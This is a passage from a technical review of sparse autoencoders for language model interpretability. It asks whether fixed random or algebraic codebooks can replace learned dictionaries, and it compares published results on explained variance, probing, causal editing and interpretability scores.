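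Information theory gives a rough idea of how many codewords are needed to approximate a random direction, and *Sparse Linear Representation* (2009) uses it to bound the error of sparse codes for such directions. Capturing half the squared length of a random direction in 2,304 dimensions takes about 1,152 bits. Naming one codeword out of 73,728 supplies only 16 bits, plus a few more for its strength.

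Mulayoff and Michaeli give a more exact bound. Even with the best codebook of this size and the best choice of codewords from it, it takes at least about 80 codewords to capture half the squared length of a typical direction, and about 170 to capture three quarters. An SAE for this model might have 160 active entries for the whole activation, so the codebook could need as many codewords for a single feature.

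If the feature always occurred alone, it would produce the same 80 codewords every time, and a researcher could learn to recognise the list. But each of the 73,728 features has its own list of 80, so the average codeword appears on 80 lists. Each codeword then responds to many unrelated things, which is the problem with single neurons that dictionaries were supposed to solve.

The lists also change when features occur together. Suppose 160 features with random directions are active at strength 1, and an encoder keeps the 160 codewords with the largest projections. Interference from the other features typically shifts each projection by about 0.26, nearly three times the 0.09 that a feature contributes to the projection on its nearest codeword. The encoder would keep that codeword on about 0.6% of inputs where the feature is active and 0.2% of inputs where it isn't.

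A trained encoder can do better because it can use directions other than the codewords to determine when an entry fires. An entry could then detect the feature reliably even though its codeword is 85° away, which may partly explain why frozen random decoders do well on some standard tests. But steering the model by strengthening that entry would add a vector almost perpendicular to the feature.

### Aligning the codebook with one rotation

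A compromise would be to keep the codebook and learn a single rotation Q, so the dictionary D becomes QD. At this size, a rotation has about 2.7 million free parameters, compared with 170 million for a learned dictionary.

As with two interchangeable codebooks, a rotation can match the codewords to every feature only if both sets have the same table of inner products, after reordering the codewords and flipping signs where needed. If two features have a cosine of 0.3, no rotation of a codebook with a coherence of 0.06 can match both exactly.

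Matching some of the features is easier. If the codebook includes the coordinate axes, a rotation can place them on any 2,304 perpendicular features, but this also determines where the other 71,424 vectors go. A general linear map can match any 2,304 linearly independent features, about 3% of the dictionary, but it changes the overlaps between codewords, so the codebook's coherence is no longer guaranteed.

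We can also estimate how well a rotation would do if the features had random directions. If we pair each feature with an arbitrary codeword and choose the rotation that best fits all the pairs, random matrix theory gives an average cosine of about 0.85√(d/N), or 0.15. Choosing the pairs more carefully would raise this somewhat, but not close to 0.7. A rotation could reach 0.7 only if the network's features were already arranged like the codebook.

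### The same solver with the correct dictionary and with others

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured how much depends on having the right directions. They generated noiseless activations x = Dz from a known dictionary D with random normal entries. In each example, k of the N features were active, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In most tests k was 10, and the number of dimensions grew with N so that recovery should be possible in theory (for instance, 47 dimensions for 100 features).

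Another experiment tested whether the methods could handle new combinations of features. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. A method that had learned to detect feature 1 from the features that occurred with it in training would therefore fail.

The main solver was FISTA, which holds the dictionary fixed and solves for each input separately. It minimises essentially the same loss as a baseline SAE, squared error plus λ times the total strength. It works much like iterative hard thresholding, except that each step moves every strength a fixed amount towards zero instead of keeping only the k largest. A strength that reaches zero can become active again later. Barin Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA with three kinds of dictionary: the correct one, one learned by alternating between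 FISTA and dictionary updates, and one taken from a trained SAE. They also ran ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching pursuit SAEs with their own encoders.

The recovery score pairs each recovered feature with a true one and averages the correlations between their strengths. A perfect score is 1.

| Dictionary | How the strengths were found | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | FISTA | at least 0.95 at every size |
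| Learned by alternating updates | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95 for smaller N, about 0.3 at N = 10,000 |
| From an SAE | The SAE's encoder | mostly 0.2 to 0.5 |
| From an SAE | FISTA | mostly 0.15 to 0.4 |

With the correct dictionary, the score on new combinations was still at least 0.83. A simple classifier that used the recovered strengths was about 97% accurate at predicting whether feature 1 was above 0.5.

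Barin Pacela and colleagues found that replacing an SAE's encoder with FISTA made little difference. At N = 5,000, it raised the score from 0.25 to at most about 0.4 across a wide range of λ values, compared with about 0.95 for the correct dictionary. Rescaling the SAE's vectors to their correct lengths didn't help either. The researchers conclude that recovery fails mainly because the dictionary vectors point in the wrong directions.

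TopK was an exception at small sizes. With 100 features, its vectors had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and it scored 0.87 on new combinations. At N = 5,000, Barin Pacela and colleagues report cosines of 0.2 to 0.35 for both the SAEs and the alternating method. (The paper is inconsistent about TopK, whose cosines stay above 0.9 at every size according to one figure caption.) About 3% of the entries that TopK activated were correct, compared with less than 1% for ReLU and JumpReLU.

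With 5,000 features, an untrained codebook would do about as well as those dictionaries, so learning seems to have achieved almost nothing. The paper's rule for choosing the dimension gives 5,000 features about 125 dimensions, where the nearest of 5,000 random vectors has a cosine of about 0.3 with any given direction.

A shortage of data could explain much of that. The larger tests used only 5,000 training examples, so with 5,000 features, each was active in about ten examples. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of 3,200 equally frequent features. But a shortage of data doesn't explain everything. With 100 features, the alternating method improved from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed around 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU fell below 0.1.

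The correct dictionary in these tests was itself a random codebook, but it worked because the activations had been built from it, just as a ParityTransformer's MLP inputs are built from its codewords. Barin Pacela and colleagues came close to testing an unrelated codebook when they started the alternating method from random directions. It scored 0.30 at first and needed about 50 rounds of updates to reach 0.94. When started from the TopK dictionary, it scored 0.87 at first and needed only five rounds. A better solver or lower coherence therefore can't make up for a dictionary that doesn't match the data.

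### Average overlap in trained dictionaries

A codebook might still fit if trained networks spread their features out as evenly as a good code does. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* shows why low average overlap is weak evidence that training finds efficient arrangements, though some researchers have taken it as a sign of this.

The paper considers the best linear readout for each feature, meaning the vector g that reads feature i at full strength, with ⟨g, f_i⟩ = 1, and picks up as little as possible from the others. The smallest achievable sum of squared interference is 1/h_i − 1, where

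h_i = f_iᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹f_i

is called the leverage of feature i. The leverages always add up to d, so the average interference is lowest when each one equals d/N. Dividing a dictionary's average by this lowest possible value gives a ratio of 1 for a perfectly even arrangement.

| Vectors | Ratio to the lowest possible interference |
|---|---|
| Random draws of matching size | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| SAE dictionaries for a randomly initialised model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
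| 24 published SAE dictionaries and 16 MLP weight matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

Random vectors are almost optimal, so it is unremarkable for a trained dictionary to come within a few percent of the optimum. Every trained dictionary did worse than random vectors. With the same training recipe, SAEs for a trained model had higher ratios than SAEs for a randomly initialised copy at all ten layers tested. The unevenness therefore seems to come from what the model learned, although only one pair of models supports this.

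The ratio also doesn't determine the directions, because rotating a dictionary leaves every leverage unchanged. In the paper's extreme example, a dictionary consists of two copies of the same d perpendicular vectors. Every leverage is ½ and the ratio is exactly 1, but features 1 and d + 1 point in the same direction, so no method can tell which of them is active.

Rotating a codebook doesn't change the leverage of its entries. Every codeword in the full Kloosterman code has the same leverage, but entries in the trained dictionaries have uneven leverage, so no rotation can turn the code into any of these dictionaries. A subset of the codewords could have uneven leverage, but choosing the right subset would require information about the network. The trained dictionaries may differ from the network's true features, and unused entries affect their leverages, so the comparison doesn't settle whether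 a rotated code could match those features.

### Geometry inherited from language

Studies of individual features show more clearly how the directions are arranged. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on passages from Wikipedia, each represented by a list of which of 10,000 common words it contains. The autoencoder learns to compress each list into far fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each word is a feature, so the true features are known, and they occur together as they do in real text.

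Words that often occurred together got similar directions. With 200 dimensions, the words clustered by meaning, such as sports or personal names. These clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, which penalises large weights. If the autoencoder keeps features separate and uses a ReLU to filter out interference, each vector needs a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about N. If it relies on patterns shared by many words instead, the squared weights add up to only about d.

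The resulting interference can be useful, as with "Christmas" and "December" in the previous section. For 81% of passages containing "Beatles", the autoencoder reconstructed the word better in context than when it was the only word on the list, because related words such as the band members' surnames added to its strength.

The number of dimensions also affects how a network arranges its features. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 synthetic features whose correlations followed a circle, like those between months. With fewer than six dimensions the feature directions formed a circle, with six to ten they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 they were perpendicular. In real text, common words can have nearly separate directions while rarer words share theirs. A single codebook geometry is unlikely to suit all these arrangements.

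Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, can predict some of these arrangements from the text alone. For simple word embeddings with enough dimensions, the inner product of two word vectors is approximately

log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is how often words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are how often each occurs. Two words that appear together twice as often as chance would suggest get an inner product of about 0.7. How often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry places the months on a closed loop, and that similar patterns place historical years along a rippling curve. They found closely matching shapes inside large language models, although the proof covers only word embeddings.

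The shapes are also robust. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, the months kept their arrangement in embeddings of moderate size, because the use of many other words also varies with the season.

A codebook could match such features after a rotation only if its inner products reproduced the statistics of how words occur together. Nothing in a formula based on finite-field arithmetic would make them do so. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that research on distributed representations has long suggested that features overlap according to meaning, and not only because a network has limited space to represent them.

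### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, may not have a single direction to match. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that refusing a request also involves several directions. The paper shows that each type of SAE makes assumptions about how concepts are arranged and misses concepts that don't fit them. For example, a TopK SAE has a fixed number of active entries, which is a handicap when some concepts need one dimension and others need several.

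The encoder causes that limitation, so changing the dictionary wouldn't remove it. A low-coherence codebook adds a second limitation. Any three lines in a plane include two that are at most 60° apart, so a codebook with coherence below ½ can have at most two vectors in any plane. It therefore can't place seven vectors in one plane, one for each day of the week, as a learned dictionary can.

Two codewords would be enough if they served as coordinates. Prieto and colleagues found networks that represent values this way, including a small one they trained to predict where one American city lies relative to another, such as to the north-west. A linear readout could recover the cities' coordinates from the network's activations, even for cities not used to fit the readout. Keeping only the activation directions for these coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing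 them lowered it to 22%. A network trained through a codebook could store such coordinates on two codewords, but for a network that is already trained, the codebook would need two codewords that happen to lie in the plane the network uses for them.

### Codes that networks develop themselves

Networks sometimes develop representations that look like codes. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 on-or-off inputs, 16 neurons and one output to detect whether both inputs in any of eight pairs were on. They found that training assigned each pair its own set of neurons, which they call a feature channel. Here are the sets for three of the pairs.

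| Pair of inputs | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| 9 and 13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| 5 and 12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Both inputs in a pair have positive weights to the same neurons. Each of these neurons computes approximately ReLU(x_i + x_j − b), which is clearly positive only when both inputs are on. Inputs from different pairs share fewer neurons (inputs 3 and 4 share only neurons 0 and 4), so they produce a weaker signal. Other neurons lower the output when only one input of a pair is on, which cancels much of the remaining false signal.

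The codes can be read from the weights without collecting activations. Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first layer's weights and paired each input with the input whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. When the network had enough training data to learn its task well, this almost always recovered every pair.

A second study, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), found similar codes in a small network with 100 features. Each feature activates a particular set of neurons. The researchers compared pairs of features whose sets had the same size. When they placed one feature's activation values on the other feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the one for the other feature. The choice of neurons therefore identifies the feature, and the exact values matter much less.

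The loss function seems to influence whether such a code forms. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* describes 400 small networks trained with either squared errors or fourth-power errors, which penalise large errors more heavily. The fourth-power networks had a ratio of about 1.0002, almost perfectly even, while the squared-error networks had ratios of 19 to 32. Language models train on neither loss, so it isn't clear which result is more relevant to them.

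These findings support the idea that networks can compute with codes, but not the use of a codebook chosen in advance. The networks learned their codes, and those codes weren't especially well separated. Treated as vectors of zeros and ones, the three codes in the table have cosines of 0.41 to 0.55 with each other, even though 16 neurons were enough to give each of the eight pairs its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because there are so many more of them than non-overlapping ones.

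That variety also makes the codes hard to guess. A network with 512 neurons has about 24 trillion possible sets of six, and a researcher couldn't use a formula to work out which ones the network uses after training. Reading the codes from the weights is more promising, but so far Adler and colleagues have mostly demonstrated this in networks with a single hidden layer trained on logical tasks.

### Moving the network towards the dictionary

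If the features don't match a well-separated dictionary, further training can change the network. Miller and colleagues started with a TopK SAE with 65,536 entries for the middle of Gemma-2-2B and trained it further with a penalty on the squared inner products between its vectors. They then froze the dictionary and inserted the SAE into the model so that all the information in the residual stream at that point passed through it. With the SAE in place, they fine-tuned its encoder and the model's attention weights on math problems.

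The features didn't become nearly perpendicular without the penalty. Adding it reduced their overlaps without significantly changing the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also made the features easier to edit. Miller and colleagues found 12 features for male first names and swapped one for another while the model solved word problems. The new name appeared in 62.2% of the answers without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty, and the edits did about as little damage to the arithmetic in both cases.

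The penalty had a less clear effect on how similar the edited answers were to the originals. Their average word-sequence overlap was 0.773 with the strongest penalty, slightly higher than the 0.763 without one, but the two weaker penalties reduced similarity. Changing a name doesn't affect the answer to a mathematical problem, so these tests don't show whether the model can handle an edit to a feature that its reasoning depends on.

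The experiment shows that a trained model can adapt to a better-separated dictionary without losing accuracy on a narrow task. But Miller and colleagues started from directions learned from the model's own activations and moved them apart. Adapting to codewords chosen without looking at the model would probably require much larger changes, and a model used for more than school mathematics might lose more accuracy.

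## What experiments with frozen random dictionaries show

Nobody seems to have tried an algebraic codebook on an already trained language model. Mack and colleagues build theirs into the network from the start. Mendoza-Smith works on trained models but learns the values in each dictionary vector. Bronzini and colleagues keep every codeword fixed, but they need labelled concepts to train a large network that maps activations to the codebook.

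The closest evidence comes from SAEs with a frozen decoder, in which the dictionary is random and only the encoder is trained. Neither a random dictionary nor an algebraic one is based on the network, and low coherence doesn't bring codewords closer to the network's features. An algebraic codebook should therefore fit a trained network about as well as a random one of the same size. This would be easy to test directly. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, a power of two, so 131,072 Kloosterman codewords could replace the random vectors in the experiments below.

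### Trained, frozen and nearly frozen

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text for each SAE. They compared these with three baselines trained on the same data.

- The frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary, and only the encoder and the offsets learn.
- The near-frozen decoder lets each dictionary vector move, as long as its cosine with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
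- The frozen encoder keeps random directions for detecting when an entry should be active. Its thresholds and its dictionary still learn.

One version of the frozen decoder draws its vectors uniformly from all directions. The other first measures how the network's activations vary, then draws more vectors along the directions where they vary most. Only the uniform version, like an algebraic codebook, uses no information about the network. The table gives averages over three runs of BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best dictionary entry.

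| SAE | Gemma, explained variance | Gemma, probing | Gemma, causal editing | Llama, explained variance | Llama, probing | Llama, causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Near-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder, matched to activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
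| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Korznikov and colleagues report in their main text that a frozen JumpReLU SAE explains 0.58 of the variance. That figure is for the version matched to the activations, and the uniform version explains only 0.46.

The dictionaries get similar probing scores. Guessing scores 0.5, and the standard deviations reach 0.05, so most of the differences in the probing columns could be noise. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of entries, a few will match almost any concept by chance. But the trained SAE leads more clearly on Gemma when the classifier may use five entries, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 for the uniform frozen decoder.

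The causal editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Gemma, the trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, while the uniform frozen decoder scores only 0.06 above it. The gap persists when more entries are active, with trained SAEs scoring 0.72 to 0.74 and frozen decoders 0.57 to 0.62 at L0 between 160 and 320. On Llama, even the trained SAE barely beats doing nothing, so its near-tie with the frozen decoder is uninformative. The same is true at layer 19 of Gemma, as Shi and colleagues note.

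To measure automated interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues tested 200 entries from each SAE on 100 passages per entry. They report an average accuracy of 0.90 for the trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the near-frozen one, but no average for the fully frozen decoder. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7.

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing score comes from a baseline with a fully frozen decoder and the editing score from one with a near-frozen decoder, and no single baseline matches the trained SAEs on every measure. Across all layers and variants, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each SAE had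 only three runs, so the nonsignificant comparisons don't show that the trained SAE and the baseline performed equally well.

### How much a near-frozen dictionary can learn

Korznikov and colleagues treat the near-frozen decoder as essentially random. They calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting vectors is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a dictionary vector matching a feature exactly, but a partial match could still be useful.

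A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°. The starting vector nearest to a feature typically has a cosine of 0.09 with it, or an angle of about 85°. Turning that vector 37° towards the feature leaves an angle of 48°, or a cosine of 0.67, just below the 0.7 that other studies count as a match. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits on Gemma, and the table adds the highest cosine that each limit allows for a typical feature.

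| Lowest cosine allowed with the starting vector | Largest turn | Highest possible cosine with the feature | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully frozen, uniform | 0° | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | Any | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

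Korznikov and colleagues take the small drop in probing and editing scores when the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95 as further evidence that the tests don't depend on learned directions. The results in the fully frozen row suggest that editing does depend on them. Letting each vector turn by just 18° closes about three quarters of the gap in causal editing and about 60% of the gap in explained variance. Nobody has checked whether the vectors turned towards real features, but training gave them something that the uniform codebook lacks.

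The near-frozen results are therefore poor evidence about codebooks, whose vectors can't turn at all. They are more informative about how SAEs learn. In one training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps, when most dictionary vectors were still close to where they started, and ended at 0.86. Small turns in many vectors at once seem to account for most of the gain in explained variance.

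### What a random codebook captures from noise

Comparing the uniform codebook's explained variance of 0.43 with the score it would get on pure noise helps show how well it fits the network. Korznikov and colleagues don't calculate the noise score, so the estimate here does not come from their paper.

To approximate a random unit vector x in 2,304 dimensions with a codebook of 73,728 random codewords, we can choose the 160 codewords with the largest projections in absolute value, then refit their strengths to minimize the error.

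1. The projection of x onto a codeword is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021.
2. The 160 chosen codewords are the top 0.22%, so their projections all lie more than about 3.07 standard deviations from zero. The squares of these projections average about 11.2/2304.
3. The squares add up to P = 160 × 11.2/2304 ≈ 0.78. If the chosen codewords were perpendicular, they would capture 78% of the squared length of x.
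4. They aren't perpendicular, partly because they all lean towards x or away from it. After refitting, the captured share is s/(1 + s), where s = P/(1 − k/d). Here s = 0.78/0.93 ≈ 0.84, which gives a share of 0.46.

These SAEs allow only positive strengths, which lowers the estimate to about 0.43. With Llama's dimensions and dictionary size it is about 0.31.

| Layer | Estimate for noise, positive strengths | Uniform frozen decoder, BatchTopK | Uniform frozen decoder, JumpReLU |
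|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The uniform codebook therefore explains about as much of the network's activations as it would of noise. Its score reflects the codebook's size and the number of active entries, and is not evidence that the codebook fits the network's features.

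Real activations are anisotropic, meaning they vary far more in some directions than in others. This matters less when the codewords are uniformly random, because the projections of any given vector onto them follow the same distribution, whether the vector is noise or a real activation. A trained encoder could still use the uneven variation to choose codewords better than the simple rule does, but it is limited because it must estimate the strengths in one pass and can't refit them. The frozen decoder matched to the activations benefits from the uneven variation, which is why it reaches 0.57.

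Counting gives a limit for even the best possible encoder. There are about 10⁴⁹⁴ ways to choose 160 codewords out of 73,728. Each choice can reconstruct anything in a subspace of 160 dimensions, which contains about 7% of the squared length of a random vector on average. The chance that it contains a share R or more is roughly

exp(−(d/2) · [κ ln(κ/R) + (1 − κ) ln((1 − κ)/(1 − R))]), with κ = k/d.

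This chance falls to 10⁻⁴⁹⁴ at R ≈ 0.73. Above that share, almost certainly no choice of 160 codewords works, so better decoding can't take a uniform codebook of this size much beyond 0.73. The trained SAE at 0.85 and the near-frozen one at 0.79 both exceed this limit. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can use more than 160 entries on some activations, which loosens the limit a little, but the near-frozen dictionary very probably exceeded it because training adapted it to the activations.

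### Frozen dictionaries for satellite images

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) made the same comparison outside language in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied two models that summarise a year of satellite images of each 10-metre patch of land as a vector. Their SAEs had 1,024 entries, with 16 active on average, and the frozen decoder used uniformly random directions. They also reconstructed the same vectors from the first 16 principal components for comparison. The last column applies the noise calculation to these sizes.

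| Model | Dimensions | Trained SAE | Frozen decoder | Principal components | Estimate for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 64 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | about 0.7 |
| Tessera | 128 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.52 | about 0.5 |

A random codebook beats principal components on AlphaEarth because it can use a different set of 16 vectors for each patch, while the principal components stay the same. But it does only slightly better than it would on noise. The trained SAE leaves 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the frozen decoder. The frozen decoder's high score also depends on AlphaEarth's small number of dimensions, since 16 active entries equal a quarter of that number, whereas 160 equal only 7% of Gemma's.

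Other tests in the study barely distinguish a trained SAE from one with a frozen decoder. Benson and colleagues compared each entry with 20 groups of land types, such as water and cropland, taken from existing maps. In one trained SAE, 88% of entries matched at most one group, compared with 89% for the frozen decoder. The high percentage in the trained SAE is therefore weak evidence that each of its entries has a single meaning.

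Benson and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. A usually inactive entry matches a group only if it is active on at least 30% of the patches in the group, or on at least 30% of the patches outside it. The average entry is active on 1.6% of all patches, so most entries match nothing. Only 8% of the trained entries matched exactly one group and 80% matched none, so an entry scores better on this test for being inactive, whatever its direction.

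Trained entries for AlphaEarth also typically varied over distances of 20 to 33 kilometres, compared with 1,240 for the original dimensions. Frozen entries varied over about 23 kilometres. The trained SAEs did slightly better on two further measures of meaning. In a single run of each, for example, they had entries for 140 map classes, compared with 129 for the frozen decoder.

### Interpretable features from an untrained network

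Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead of the dictionary. They replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers and trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the activations. They then had a language model describe 100 entries from each SAE and measured how well the descriptions identified the words that activated each entry.

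Entries from the random networks scored about as well as entries from the trained ones in the larger models, but noticeably worse in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell close to chance.

A random network can't have learned any concepts, but it still passes on information about its input. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of feature directions, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, which has the same strengths z and new directions WD. An SAE can therefore still find entries for particular words, and such entries are easy to describe. In one random network, for example, one entry responded to "trainers" and another to "papers".

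Dictionary entries for trained and random networks differ in how many different words activate them. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, and some of these broad entries still had accurate descriptions. In random networks, entries mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues argue that an average interpretability score doesn't reveal this difference. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained network.

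This experiment suggests that detecting single words is enough for a good interpretability score, and the trained encoder of a frozen-decoder SAE can learn to do that. The evidence about fixed codebooks is only indirect, because every dictionary in the experiment was learned.

### Tests that do detect learning

Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers that predict chess moves. The board position is known at every move, so they could test whether the SAE's entries were enough to reconstruct it. The reconstruction score was 0.85 for a trained transformer and 0.01 for a random one. Classifiers trained directly on the activations reached 0.98, so the SAEs still missed some of the information about the board.

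The most informative test of frozen dictionaries comes from Makelov and others, and Shi and colleagues also describe it. In this test, GPT-2 must pick the right name in a sentence about giving. The researchers replaced GPT-2's activation with one from a different sentence, then checked whether changing a few SAE entries could have the same effect on the answer. A frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries. Unlike probing, this test depends on the directions of the dictionary vectors, because an edit adds and removes those vectors.

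*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a similar result with a random encoder. Its method matches corresponding items, for example in biomedical vocabularies or formal mathematics, by comparing their active SAE entries and giving rare entries more weight. To test whether sparsity and this weighting were enough on their own, the paper replaces the trained encoder with a random one that has the same 131,072 entries and the same sparsity. The random encoder did worse than the unprocessed activations on every task, and the trained SAE clearly beat it on the biomedical tasks. This baseline is more restrictive than Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-encoder setup, which still trains the thresholds and the dictionary.

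The standard benchmark, SAEBench, has problems of its own. Shi and colleagues summarise an audit in which Chanin tested it on synthetic data with known features. On the usual probing test, dictionaries scored above 0.99 even though their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. One concept-removal test ranked a dictionary of the true features, with exactly correct strengths, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Automated interpretability scores were too noisy to distinguish reliably between similar SAEs.

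Explained variance avoids the noise, but a dictionary could explain most of the variance and still miss the part of the activation that drives the output. Shi and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and others that splits the representation of a concept into a small part, with 6 to 7% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the small part for another concept's put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped.

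A dictionary entry can closely match a feature's direction and still fail to detect it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network with 22 well-represented features. In a poorly trained SAE, all 22 features had a dictionary vector with an absolute cosine of at least 0.9, but for 17 of them that entry never became active when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, this happened for two features. One cause is that the network stores some pairs of features as opposite directions. A single dictionary vector then matches both features if the sign is ignored, but an entry with only positive strengths responds to just one of them. A researcher could steer with the entry in either direction but couldn't use it to detect the other feature. In a published SAE for GPT-2, Bal found close matches for only seven of 83 concepts, and one of those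 seven had the same kind of failure.

### Unnecessary learning or insensitive tests

If learned directions were unnecessary, a codebook could replace the dictionary with little loss. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that learned directions may be unnecessary because the encoder mainly learns to choose suitable combinations from a dictionary rich enough to express almost anything. This hypothesis fits the probing results well, since probing depends only on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines.

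Freezing the dictionary doesn't remove the need for training. The encoder for Gemma has about 170 million learned values, as many as the dictionary contains, and training it took about 12 hours on a data-centre GPU. Freezing the decoder halves the number of learned values, and generating the dictionary from a formula would also save the memory needed to store it. The untrained random encoder in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* did worse than using the activations directly.

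The alternative explanation is that learning matters but the usual tests can't detect it. Heap and colleagues' results support this for automated interpretability, and Chanin's audit supports it for probing. The fully frozen decoder does much worse on tests that depend on the direction of the dictionary vectors, such as reconstruction and editing. Trained and frozen SAEs may also tie because the trained one is a weak baseline. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiment, most trained SAEs recovered fewer than 10% of the features. Comparing two dictionaries that both miss most features reveals little about the value of finding them.

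Both explanations can be right, for different uses. A fixed dictionary with a trained encoder may be good enough for detecting a concept, while editing and reconstruction need learned directions. The evidence that editing needs them is still limited, since it comes from one layer of Gemma and one task in GPT-2.

None of these three studies seems to have drawn a dedicated published reply. The closest is the survey by Shi and colleagues, which concludes that the frozen baselines limit what particular scores can establish but don't show that dictionary learning fails in general. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test separately. Running the uniform frozen decoder and an algebraic codebook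 on the chess and name tasks would test more directly whether a formula can replace a learned dictionary.
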